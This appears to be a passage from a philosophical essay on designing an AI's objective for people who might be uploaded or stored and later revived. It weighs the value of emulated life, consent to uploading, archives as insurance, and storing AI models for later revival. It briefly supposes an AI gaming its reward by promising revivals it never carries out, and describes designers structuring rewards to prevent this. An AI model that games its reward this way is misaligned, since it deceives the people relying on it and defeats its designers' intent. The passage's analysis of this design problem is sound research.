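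The argument about w is weaker if emulations would have much better lives. Bostrom and Shulman expect that uploaded people could think orders of magnitude faster. If Marta can have 40 more years in her body or the equivalent of 1,000 as an emulation, uploading is better for her whenever w is above 0.04.

But she could also live her 40 years and upload at the end, which is worth 40 + 1,000w instead of 1,000w. Uploading also can't be undone if the biological view is right. The main risk of waiting is that she might die suddenly and leave nothing to scan. If the chance of that is one in five, uploading at once is better for her when w is above 0.2, but if it is one in fifty, waiting is better whatever w is. So the designer can leave w unsettled only if people are well protected in the meantime.

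### Bad lives, scarce places and volunteers

Someone who thinks most lives contain more bad than good will reject the whole argument. If an average year of life is worth −1, the living outcome in the table scores −80 trillion, and total loss looks better. Storage is then riskier than destruction, because somebody might revive the stored people, who would live through more bad years.

Still, this view gives less support to killing than it seems to. A life that wasn't worth starting may still be worth continuing for the person who has it, and most people want theirs to continue. An AI able to store 8 billion people could presumably treat a great deal of pain instead. These points won't persuade someone who thinks no amount of happiness makes up for severe suffering, but the consent rule limits how they may act on that belief.

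The argument also gives no guidance when the AI can't keep everyone alive. Imagine a disaster in which it has the resources either to shelter 1 million people or to store 100 million who would otherwise die, including that million. If q is 0.25 and a revived life would be as good as a sheltered one, storage is the better choice when

100 million × w × 0.25 > 1 million, so w > 0.04.

Here the designer has to answer the question of w. One partial answer is to let people use their own values. Someone who expects to wake up after storage might give up a place in the shelter to someone who doesn't. This is fair only if the AI didn't cause the shortage. Choices forced in that way also make consent to uploading doubtful.

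An AI that counts living bodies would have a reason to stop people who want to upload. The consent rule lets them go ahead. A woman with a terminal illness who believes that w is 1 can act on that belief, and if she is wrong, her mistake is about her own life. The AI should first make sure that she means it. Heitzig and Potham find that their objective can lead an AI to ask for confirmation before it obeys an order. In a simple case where the person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the AI asks once more and then obeys. Asking a few more times would be reasonable before an irreversible upload.

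### The archive as insurance

An AI should earn credit for archiving people whom nobody could keep alive, because the archive gives them a chance of revival. For each person, the credit is w × q × the value of the revived life, the same amount by which the chance of revival reduced Marta's expected loss. This credit should be added to the reward for protecting the living, but the AI should earn it only when it has no way to keep the person alive. Otherwise, it might store Marta now for the sake of a very long revived life, although she would do better to live out her 40 years first.

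The AI shouldn't estimate q itself, since it could get more reward by promising revivals it never carries out. The designers could instead reward it once people wake up, for each good year they then live, scaled by w. They would still have to choose w, but a mistake in w would do less harm, because an AI that followed the consent rule couldn't use a high w as an excuse to store people against their will.

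This kind of insurance could be valuable to everyone at once. If there is a 10% chance that a catastrophe will kill everybody, an archive with w at 0.5 and q at 0.25 is worth about as much to the people in it as cutting that risk to 8.75%. But q has to be the chance of revival after that catastrophe, when there may be nobody left to run the equipment. If q is only 1%, the archive is worth as much as cutting the risk from 10% to 9.95%, and the money might do more good if spent on preventing the catastrophe.

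Bostrom and Shulman suggest a comparable policy for AI systems that might have interests. They want developers to keep enough information to reconstruct the most advanced models, so that someone could revive them later and give them better lives. They think it may be reasonable to spend around 0.1% of the models' running budget on this storage. The case for storage is stronger for AI systems than for people because an exact copy of a program can be restarted without loss. For someone who holds Olson's view, w is 0 and a brain scan has no insurance value, so the AI would do better to spend that person's share on lowering their risk of dying.
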